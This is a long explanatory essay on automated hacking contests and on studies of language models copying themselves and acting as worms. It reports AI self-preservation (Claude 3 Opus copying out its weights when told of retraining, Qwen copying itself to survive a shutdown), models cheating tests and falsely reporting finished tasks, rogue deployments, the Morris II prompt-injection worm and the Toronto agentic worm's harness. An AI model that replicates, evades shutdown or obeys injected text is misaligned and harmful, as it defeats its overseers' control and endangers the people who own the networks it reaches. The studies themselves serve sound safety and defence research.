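Mechanical Phish exploited the most services and had the fewest of its own exploited, but its repairs kept it from winning. Its developers, Team Shellphish, had expected successful attacks on about 70 percent of the services, so a few hours before the start they set it to repair everything it could. The seven systems exploited only 20 of the 82 services. Mechanical Phish lost around 17,000 points while its services were offline, and 17 of its 78 repairs broke the service or slowed it down too much. Team Shellphish calculated that Mechanical Phish would have won if it had repaired only the services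 it could exploit itself.

Fuzyll's totals imply that each of the 20 exploited services was under successful attack for about 13 rounds on average. Repairing one of these services early gained far more points than it lost, but repairing any of the other 62 brought no benefit. Since all 82 had known flaws, the high score for doing nothing mostly reflects how weak the attackers were. Fuzyll considered the game well designed and the problem hard. Price and colleagues thought that attacks by the organisers, as in the qualifying round, might have made defence more worthwhile.

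### Last place among the humans

DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, held its own capture-the-flag contest immediately afterwards. Its organisers adopted DARPA's format so that Mayhem, the winning machine, could enter. Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team in 14th place had 73,368, and the winner, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley advised, had 113,555.

Brumley called Mayhem competitive because it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The small gap to 14th place is weak evidence that it was competitive, since the scoring gave so many points for services that nobody attacked. Brumley's examples better illustrate how its skills differed from those of the human players. Humans could guess which code looked suspicious and invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem could only look for the kinds of flaw its developers had programmed it to find.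 But when the Carnegie Mellon players suspected one line of code and could not work out how to exploit it, Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

Shellphish had also qualified as a human team, and its members let Mechanical Phish play alongside them. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, report that the system started its own search from the inputs people typed while exploring a service. It found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities this way.

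### A closed arena with real kinds of flaw

In DARPA's contest, as in Core War, the programmers could not intervene and nobody kept anything of value on the machines. But a Core War program can overwrite any address, while a system in DARPA's contest first had to find a mistake in someone else's code. According to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine* (2016), the services imitated real software and had the types of flaws that programmers really introduce. One service recreated the flaw that Slammer had exploited.

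The contest also used automated tests in place of users, which Core War lacks. The tests checked in every round that each service still worked, so a system could not protect a service by making it useless.

Some teams gave their systems tricks that the organisers had not intended. One system added a decoy to the services it repaired, an obvious flaw that could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Several teams hid back doors in their repairs in case a rival copied the repairs, though none did. Another system's exploits left the victim's computer running an endless loop, which could slow its other services and lower their scores.

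Mechanical Phish's repairs included an instruction that froze a common tool for analysing programs. The organisers used the same tool to show the battle to the audience, so their display froze too. The servers had no link to the outside, but the code still disrupted a machine its developers had not targeted, because people had carried it there for another purpose.

The methods for finding DECREE exploits also worked on other systems, though the exploits themselves did not. An earlier version of Mayhem had already searched 37,391 ordinary Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents per bug. It turned 250 of them into exploits that could give an intruder control of the machine.

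### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA followed the 2016 contest with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams access to language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, calls the earlier contest a proof of concept on a contrived computer and the new one an attempt at practical results. The new systems worked with the source code of real open-source software, such as the network tool Wireshark, after the organisers had inserted flaws modelled on old ones.

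Seven finalists ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each had up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined all seven and found that they used language models alongside older methods, not as a replacement. Every system still used fuzzing. In six, language models wrote short programs that generated promising inputs for the fuzzer. Five also had a model try to construct an input that triggered a suspected flaw. Models also wrote the repairs, which the systems tested by rebuilding the software and running the input that had exposed the flaw.

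DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11.

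DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but finding and repairing one flaw could involve several tasks. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts four kinds of success as a task: demonstrating a flaw, repairing it, judging a report about it, and linking these results together. Different teams also often worked on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found.

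Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits in second place. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, were closest behind Team Atlanta early on but then almost stopped scoring, probably because one version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space and overwhelmed their systems. Nine years after Mayhem broke down, much of the difficulty was still in keeping a complicated system running without its developers.

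No team could score by attacking another. Zhang and colleagues explain that the point values reflected how much work a result would save a software developer. A repair earned up to 6 points, and an input that demonstrated a flaw earned up to 2. Breaking into a rival's copy would have saved developers no work, which suggests why it earned nothing. The organizers probably also had less reason to reward finished exploits once the targets were real programs, because an exploit for a flaw they hadn't planted might work on other people's computers. To demonstrate a flaw, a system only had to make the program fail, for example by crashing it, rather than take control of it as systems had to in 2016.

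Part of the old contest remained, because the organisers tested each repair against the inputs that every team had found. A rival's discovery could still expose an incomplete repair.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. Automated systems had gone from finding bugs planted in a toy operating system to finding unknown ones in software that people depend on.

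## Tests of whether language models can copy themselves

Worms such as Slammer copied themselves only because their authors had programmed them to, and the systems in DARPA's contests, which had no such programming, attacked software without copying themselves. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself without being programmed to.

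### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), on the same subject, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot chooses the actions it expects to produce the most chess. It will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, which would let it play more, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. It will therefore break into other machines and copy itself. It will also protect its goal from changes, because a later version with a different goal would play less chess.

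Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected any sufficiently advanced system to have them "unless explicitly counteracted". Writers on AI safety often call them instrumental goals, because the system pursues them as a means to other goals.

The argument applies to an AI system only if the system plans ahead and understands that people can switch it off. It does not apply to worms, which do not choose their actions by predicting the results. Omohundro reasoned about an idealised agent and reported no experiments. Language models later made experiments possible. Most of these experiments have tested whether a model can copy itself when told to, which is easier to measure than whether it would try unprompted.

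### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined a broader ability, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Most of them worked at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

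- earn money, for example through freelance work or crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a plan has failed and try a different one.

The system does not have to be able to escape from its developer, because someone else might steal or leak its weights.

METR built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks that it considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A person supervised the runs and intercepted anything that might affect outsiders, such as emails. When an agent refused a task, the supervisor replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", because the test measured ability, not willingness.

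The four agents completed their assigned task in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a computer's files, and at least one made a phone call, looked up a number on Wikipedia and listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included installing an open-weight model on a rented server. One agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a password by email, but it researched a different person with the same name. Another had to set up its harness to restart after a crash, and tested its work with a command that would have shut the harness down if it had actually been on that machine.

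Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but warned that the tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

### Fudan University's tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only whether models could copy themselves, not whether they could obtain money. In late 2024 they reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves on the same machine. One model succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine.

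*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32 models. Each model started in a container, a closed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer, and had to set up a working copy of itself in a second container on the same server. The researchers gave it the address and login details for requesting that container. Its files included its weights, its harness and the scripts that start them. The model had no instructions for the procedure, and the researchers deliberately left the list of software to install incomplete. A trial succeeded if the copy was running by the end and answered a greeting.

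Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials, though elsewhere the paper gives the number as nine. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in seven trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to copy themselves more often.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models on related tasks and reported that they mostly failed. Pan and colleagues suspected that those tests had not brought out the models' full abilities, and criticised the companies for not publishing their harnesses. Both sets of results can be right, however, because the tasks also differed. One of OpenAI's tasks was to write a server that took requests for a language model and checked users through the Bitcoin network, while Fudan's models had a complete,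 working system to copy.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, tests the parts of replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and continuing to run outside human control. The tests simulate most outside services, such as payment processors.

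In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of seven models had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine groups. This measure is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten. An agent that has to complete several steps in a row, and might attract attention each time it fails, would need to be much more reliable.

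The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed to produce fake identity documents that could pass a simple check, and had trouble getting model weights out of systems with realistic security and setting up copies that kept running. Some failures were hard to interpret because models sometimes identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing a task when they had done nothing.

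The AI Security Institute reasoned that a model that fails some of the tasks in its replication tests probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that several of the abilities involved were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

### Palisade Research's test

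Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American group that studies risks from AI, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* on 7 May 2026. Their test combined copying with a break-in. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application on another computer, use it to get login details, copy a model and its harness onto that computer, and start them. The instructions named the target and set out these goals but did not describe the flaw. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

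The table gives the results for the first target. The number before the B in a Qwen model's name is its total number of parameters in billions.

| Model | What it installed | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
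| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The highest figure, 81 percent, is the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed another model, Qwen, rather than itself. Min (2026) explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Anthropic and OpenAI do not make their models' files public, so the researchers had Claude and GPT install Qwen instead. Qwen would then have to attack the next computer in the chain, and it succeeds much less often than Opus 4.6.

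Air and colleagues used the Claude and GPT results to estimate what open-weight models might do once they were equally capable. They noted that Qwen3.6-27B already matched GPT-5.4 at 33 percent, although GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model. With so few attempts, either rate could be off by about 14 percentage points.

To test whether the copies could make further copies, the researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and started new attempts from them against other targets. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each step, the chance of succeeding at all three steps would be about 1 in 1,000.

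In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The model found a different kind of flaw in each of the three targets. The researchers had set up each machine so that the name "target-1" led to the next one, and every copy could therefore use the same instructions.

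### Was the task too easy?

Critics of the Fudan experiments objected that copying files and running a start-up script on one server is routine work for a language model. Pan and colleagues pointed out that the models had to work out the procedure and fix problems, and that people already give AI agents access to other machines.

In Palisade's test, installing the copy was often harder than breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 attempts but produced a working copy in only two. Some models ran out of context, the limited amount of text they can work with at once, and some transfers took too long. The difference partly reflects how easy the researchers had made the break-in.

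Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" (*The Guardian*, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). O'Reilly still saw value in the research, but thought the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had a single, simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the web application stored login details for the whole computer, which real applications rarely do. They reply that such flaws regularly turn up in real software, that models are getting better at finding harder ones, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in.

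Another objection is that replication alone proves little about a language model's abilities, because anyone could put the model's files into an ordinary worm that would do all the work of spreading them. The test should be whether a model can spread where an ordinary worm would fail. The chain through four countries is some evidence that it can, because Qwen found a new way into each target, while Slammer carried one exploit and could enter only machines with that flaw.

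### How long the weights take to move

Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB

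Slammer was 376 bytes long, so the model is more than 140 million times as big. There are 8 bits in a byte, so over a connection of 100 million bits a second, the transfer takes

54 billion × 8 / 100 million = 4,320 seconds, or 72 minutes

Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the file smaller, usually with some loss of quality. The table compares three cases, assuming the transfer can use the whole connection. The last row uses the size Palisade gives for the larger Qwen model.

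| Model | Size | 100 million bits a second | 1 billion bits a second | 10 billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |

In Palisade's chain, each step took 54 minutes on average, including the break-in and installation, so the connections must have been faster than 100 million bits a second or the files smaller than 54 GB. Moving the weights between data centres therefore need not take long.

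The experts in Live Science also expected such a large transfer to stand out on a monitored network. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could look for large transfers and unusual activity on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models. But they argue that both are normal in organisations that work with AI, and that the agents moved the files in several ways. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and the researchers cite a 2024 estimate by the security company Mandiant that organisations typically take 10 days to notice an intrusion.

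Agents sometimes avoided the transfer between the two machines by downloading Qwen from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Such a download looks like ordinary use of the site, but it works only if the model is open-weight and the target can reach the internet.

The hardware requirement is harder to overcome, because a target needs GPUs with enough memory and few computers on the internet have them. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such machines with flaws that current open-weight models can exploit. Their experiment did not test this search because the agents already had each target's address.

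### Would a model copy itself without being told to?

Pan and colleagues reported one case of copying "without explicit instructions". They told Qwen2.5-72B, in a file, that its system would be shut down permanently and replaced, and asked it to keep the system operating during the upgrade. The model copied itself to another machine, which was a reasonable way to carry out that request. It therefore chose replication as a means to a goal, as Omohundro predicted, but the researchers had given it a goal close to survival.

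Air and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an experiment on Claude 3 Opus. Researchers trained the model on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took the opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although it found that models' ability to self-replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. So models have made such attempts, but mostly in situations designed to provoke them.

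A model could also have a motive unrelated to survival. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might take extra computing power because its training rewards it for solving problems by any available means. Agents routinely tried to cheat in METR's hardest tests in 2026.

### Money, hardware and shutdown

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which Pan and colleagues quote, METR analysed what would happen after an AI agent successfully copied itself. The analysis starts from the premise that an agent with harmful goals can do only limited damage while people can easily catch it and shut it down. Copying gives the agent ways to avoid shutdown, but a working copy still has to pay for its computing, or steal it, and keep people from turning it off.

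Renting the single GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour by Palisade's figures, so each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running. It would also need an account with a GPU rental company, which may ask for identification. The models tested in RepliBench had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but all failed its identity check.

A stolen GPU costs nothing, but its owner may notice it is busy and switch it off. For the number of copies to grow, each one must produce more than one working copy on average before someone stops it. If a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B, a copy needs more than three attempts. At about 50 minutes per attempt, it must go undetected for over two and a half hours, plus the time needed to find suitable targets.

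Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, in this simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for Code Red and 1.2 hours for WannaCry. Palisade describes the result as an upper limit because real targets would be harder to find and better defended. The simulation also seems to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen.

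Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told *The Guardian* that the world was "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. METR was more cautious in its assessment of whether agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments" in early 2026, in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

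### Replication as a red line

By 2024 several public statements treated self-replication as a limit that AI should not cross, but they drew the line in different places. Pan and colleagues quote three of them:

- A statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists held that an AI system should need people's express consent and help before it can copy or improve itself.
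- The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a ban on attempts, whether or not they succeed, because an attempt reveals unacceptable intent.
- Governments at the AI summit in Seoul listed replication "without explicit human approval or permission" among the ways a system might evade human oversight.

Pan and colleagues concluded that AI systems had already passed the red line. That is a fair reading of the scientists' statement, since 11 models copied themselves without assistance. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so the main experiment didn't involve replication without permission or the intent that concerned Russell.

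As models have improved on these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have given replication less weight in their safety policies. In 2023 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework placed a model in its highest risk category if the model could survive and replicate profitably with minimal human instruction. The 2025 version made replication a subject for research, so it no longer affects whether OpenAI releases a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. In 2024 Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not automatically require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped the ability from the thresholds for them.

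This change is arguably reasonable, because Fudan's results suggest that a model can copy itself long before it can support itself or hide. But with the change in place, when Palisade published its results in May 2026, a high score on such a test did not by itself require either company to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards.

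## Worms driven by language models: two experiments of 2026

A piece of text can behave like a worm if language models read it and act on it. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, named after the worm of 1988. It spread between email assistants that use a language model to draft replies and look up relevant old messages as they write. Morris II was a passage in an email, worded so that the model would follow it as an instruction and copy it into the reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the passage and might look it up later. The passage could also contain a payload, such as an instruction to include private details from other messages.

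The passage served as both data and instructions, like the description in von Neumann's machine. The mail system copied the passage without interpreting it, and the model followed the instructions in it.

Morris II did not take control of any computer. It spread through language models, but they did not plan its attacks, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In June 2026 these researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, reported on a worm in which a language model did plan the attacks. Anthropic followed in October with a study of whether small models could copy themselves onto household devices.

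### How the Toronto worm used captured machines

The Toronto team wanted to know whether small, free models could be dangerous, because public debate had concentrated on the largest ones. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and gave it no extra training. Each copy of the worm was an agent that worked through the same cycle:

1. It looked for other machines on the network and chose one.
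2. It examined the machine for weaknesses and tried to exploit one.
3. If it gained administrator rights, it copied its harness to the machine and started a new agent there.
4. If the machine had a suitable GPU, it installed the language model there too. If not, the new agent sent its requests to a captured machine that had one.

A camera or an office computer far too weak to run the model could therefore still host a working agent. If a machine with a GPU was overloaded or went offline, requests went to another one. The worm needed no account with an AI company, so no company could stop it by closing an account. It did need a model before it had captured any GPU on the network, so the researchers assumed that it had already taken over some machines with GPUs elsewhere.

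The agents also cooperated. Each agent reserved its target so that no others would attack the same one. It also shared any passwords it found. Unlike a new copy of the Morris worm, a new agent learned from its parent which targets remained.

A small model did badly when it issued commands directly. It lost track of its goal as the output of earlier commands built up, tried steps in the wrong order, and kept trying attacks that could not work. The harness therefore split each decision into several requests to the model, such as one to produce a plan and another to check that plan against what had already failed. Ordinary code handled much of the routine work of installing a copy, and the model stepped in when something went wrong. Guan and colleagues think the harness limits what such an agent can do more than the model does.

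### Fifteen runs in an invented company

The researchers released the worm into FakeCorp, an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. The machines included servers, workstations and simple connected devices, with various versions of Linux and Windows. Five were supposed to have GPUs. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. Some were published flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits. Others were general mistakes with no ready-made exploit, such as a default password or a badly written web form.

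The worm started on one machine and knew nothing about the network. The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without intervening. The agents made 954 attempts to attack a machine in all:

| Stage | Successful attempts | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gained administrator rights | 346 | 44% | 36% |
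| Started a new agent | 306 | 88% | 32% |

Exploitation succeeded in 36 percent of all 954 attempts. The paper gives the rate "over all attempts" as 44 percent, but that figure covers only attempts that had already identified the weakness.

Across the 15 runs, the worm took over an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70 percent of the network, and started agents on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The paper gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8 percent, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of machines on which the worm identified a weakness.

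When an agent found the weakness but failed to exploit it, the usual reason was faulty attack code, which accounted for 288 of the 439 failures. In another 108, the agent knew what kind of flaw it was looking for but could not find the exact place. The model did worst with Windows and with web applications, where it sometimes invented addresses. It succeeded in exploiting general weaknesses 55 percent of the time and published flaws 52 percent of the time. These rates are higher than the raw 44 percent because they give every machine equal weight, while the raw figure counts every failed attempt on the hardest machines.

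Several agents could try a difficult machine in turn, each with a different approach, so the worm spread much further than you would expect from its success rate per attempt. In one run it reached 27 machines in five generations. Two runs continued to a seventh generation.

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network. Slammer's infections had at first doubled in less than ten seconds, but Slammer only had to send each target one packet, while the Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to a language model per target. Code Red's infections grew exponentially because every new copy joined the search for targets, whereas the Toronto worm's captures grew roughly linearly at first and then more slowly, so extra agents did not speed it up much. The worm may have captured the easiest machines first, leaving a growing number of agents to work on harder ones.

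The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so all the agents in these runs shared them, including agents on machines that were supposed to have their own. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers therefore showed that the worm could spread and that it could set up its own model, but not both in the same run. They also warn that the measured speed may be too high, since an attacker who started with a single GPU would have had to wait for it.

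### Flaws newer than the model

Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent) on these machines. For two of the flaws, both in Linux, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts.

The worm relied on a collection of documents about known vulnerabilities, which its harness could search, and the model did not discover these flaws itself. For the two Linux flaws, a single document with public exploit instructions was enough. The worm can therefore use a new exploit without changes to its code, as long as someone adds a description to the collection. Guan and colleagues estimate that this could happen within hours of publication. By comparison, many users still had not installed the patch against WannaCry eight weeks after its release.

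### Fifteen television boxes

The Toronto worm relied on GPUs that most homes do not have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examined whether a worm could replicate without such GPUs. They were interested in cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, which are often badly secured.

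The researchers tested separate parts of the problem. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine kinds of hardware and succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, each of which ran one piece of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the whole model.

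The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose an attack takes 200 requests, in line with the "hundreds" that the Toronto worm needed, and the model writes 500 tokens for each. At that speed the attack takes

200 × 500 / 0.39 = about 256,000 seconds, or three days

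Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a worm of this kind to have a doubling time of days. Growing from one copy to a million requires 20 doublings. That would take 60 days if the worm doubled every three days, but less than three minutes at Slammer's initial rate.

The copying test used different equipment: eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one of them, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a language model running on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole sequence. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

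Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. A language model can pass on an explanation, whereas the unbeaten program in Darwin passed on only a number. Unlike Tierra's programs, it also does not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They thought small models that spread by copying their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. In early December the forecast still had a few weeks to run. Even if it comes true, the small model will have matched GLM-5.2 only on a simplified test, and it would still have to get into real devices and run on them.

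### Did anything copy itself?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, thought Anthropic had not shown self-replication, hacking or agency. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and had still failed to support its headline. The researchers' own software had started the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login.

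Every device had an open port that accepted commands from anyone, so no hacking was needed. For this reason, the researchers called their result an upper limit on real-world success. The test measured what a worm could do after getting in. Palisade's test in May had required a break-in, although an easy one.

The objection about self-replication is partly right. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and the model that the worm installed on each device did not. Switching off the server would have left nothing to direct further copying, but Zhou and Freeman warn of a worm with no central point to shut off. Their argument depends on small models becoming good enough to direct the copying.

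It matters less that people told the models to spread. Such experiments cannot show whether a model would try to spread by itself, but criminals could give the same instruction. Experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's test were more concerned about that than about an AI system acting on its own.

The Toronto experiment answers more of Kurtzer's objections, as a comparison of the two replication tests shows:

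| | Toronto worm | Anthropic's copying test |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 33 virtual machines | 8 cloud computers imitating Android devices |
| Way in | Many kinds of planted weakness | An open port with no login |
| Where the model in charge ran | On a shared pool of GPUs | On a separate server |
| Trials | 15, of seven days each | 5 |
| Result | New agents on 20.4 machines on average | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

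The Dispute Index lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* among those who raised objections like Kurtzer's to the Anthropic study. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models acquire such abilities.

### When one patch is not enough

Guan and colleagues argue that patching, the usual defence, fails against a worm like theirs. If a worm has only one exploit, it can infect only machines with that flaw, so a patch that everyone installs ends the outbreak. But a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine can still infect patched machines that have another weakness.

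Suppose a company has 100 computers. Forty have only flaw A, 30 have only flaw B, 20 have both and 10 have neither. A worm that can exploit only A can reach 60 of them, but none after the company patches A. A worm that can exploit both flaws can reach 90, and 50 after the patch.

Earlier worms also had several ways in. The Morris worm had four, and NotPetya combined two exploits with stolen passwords. But their programmers chose those methods in advance, so anyone who took the code apart could list them and block each one. The Toronto worm carried no fixed set of methods. Its success with general weaknesses is the best evidence for the argument, because no single patch removes careless passwords or badly written web forms.

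It is harder to say how far the worm would get on a real network. All 33 machines had a weakness that the researchers knew could be exploited, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or other defensive software. Every machine could also contact every other, which the researchers call a worst case. They say they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones.

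The 954 attempts produced 306 new agents, or one for every 3.1 attempts. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness and the agents chose targets at random, they would need roughly 31 attempts for each new agent. An attempt on a secure machine might be shorter if the agent gave up, or longer if it kept pursuing flaws that didn't exist. Agents in FakeCorp sometimes pursued such flaws, even though every machine there had a real one.

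The worm was also conspicuous. It contacted its other copies through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to captured machines and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so this does not show that every such worm would be easy to detect. They also did not show that the model could hide its activity if asked. Jamieson O'Reilly's point about monitoring, which Futurism quoted about Palisade's test, applies here too, because this experiment had no defenders to respond to what the monitoring showed.

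Speed currently favours the defenders. Nobody could have reacted to Slammer in time, but a company has five days before a worm like this one reaches half its network. That advantage should shrink as models and GPUs get faster, and it only helps if somebody is monitoring the devices, which the owner of a television box usually isn't doing. A worm on household devices might spread slowly and still be very hard to remove, because each owner would have to discover the infection.

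Many of the recommended defences are old. Dividing a network into sections limits how many machines a captured computer can contact, and requiring a fresh login for every connection makes a stolen password less useful. Installing patches quickly removes one of the ways in. Guan and colleagues also suggest that companies use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, though this helps only if they can fix what it finds.

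Guan and colleagues also say that the worm removes the economic barrier to attacks, because it runs on its victims' computers and costs the attacker nothing more after it starts. This is true only of spreading the worm, not of building it. Six researchers contributed to the Toronto worm, and they say the harness was the deciding factor. But once someone has written a good harness, less skilled people can use it.

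### Containment and withheld details

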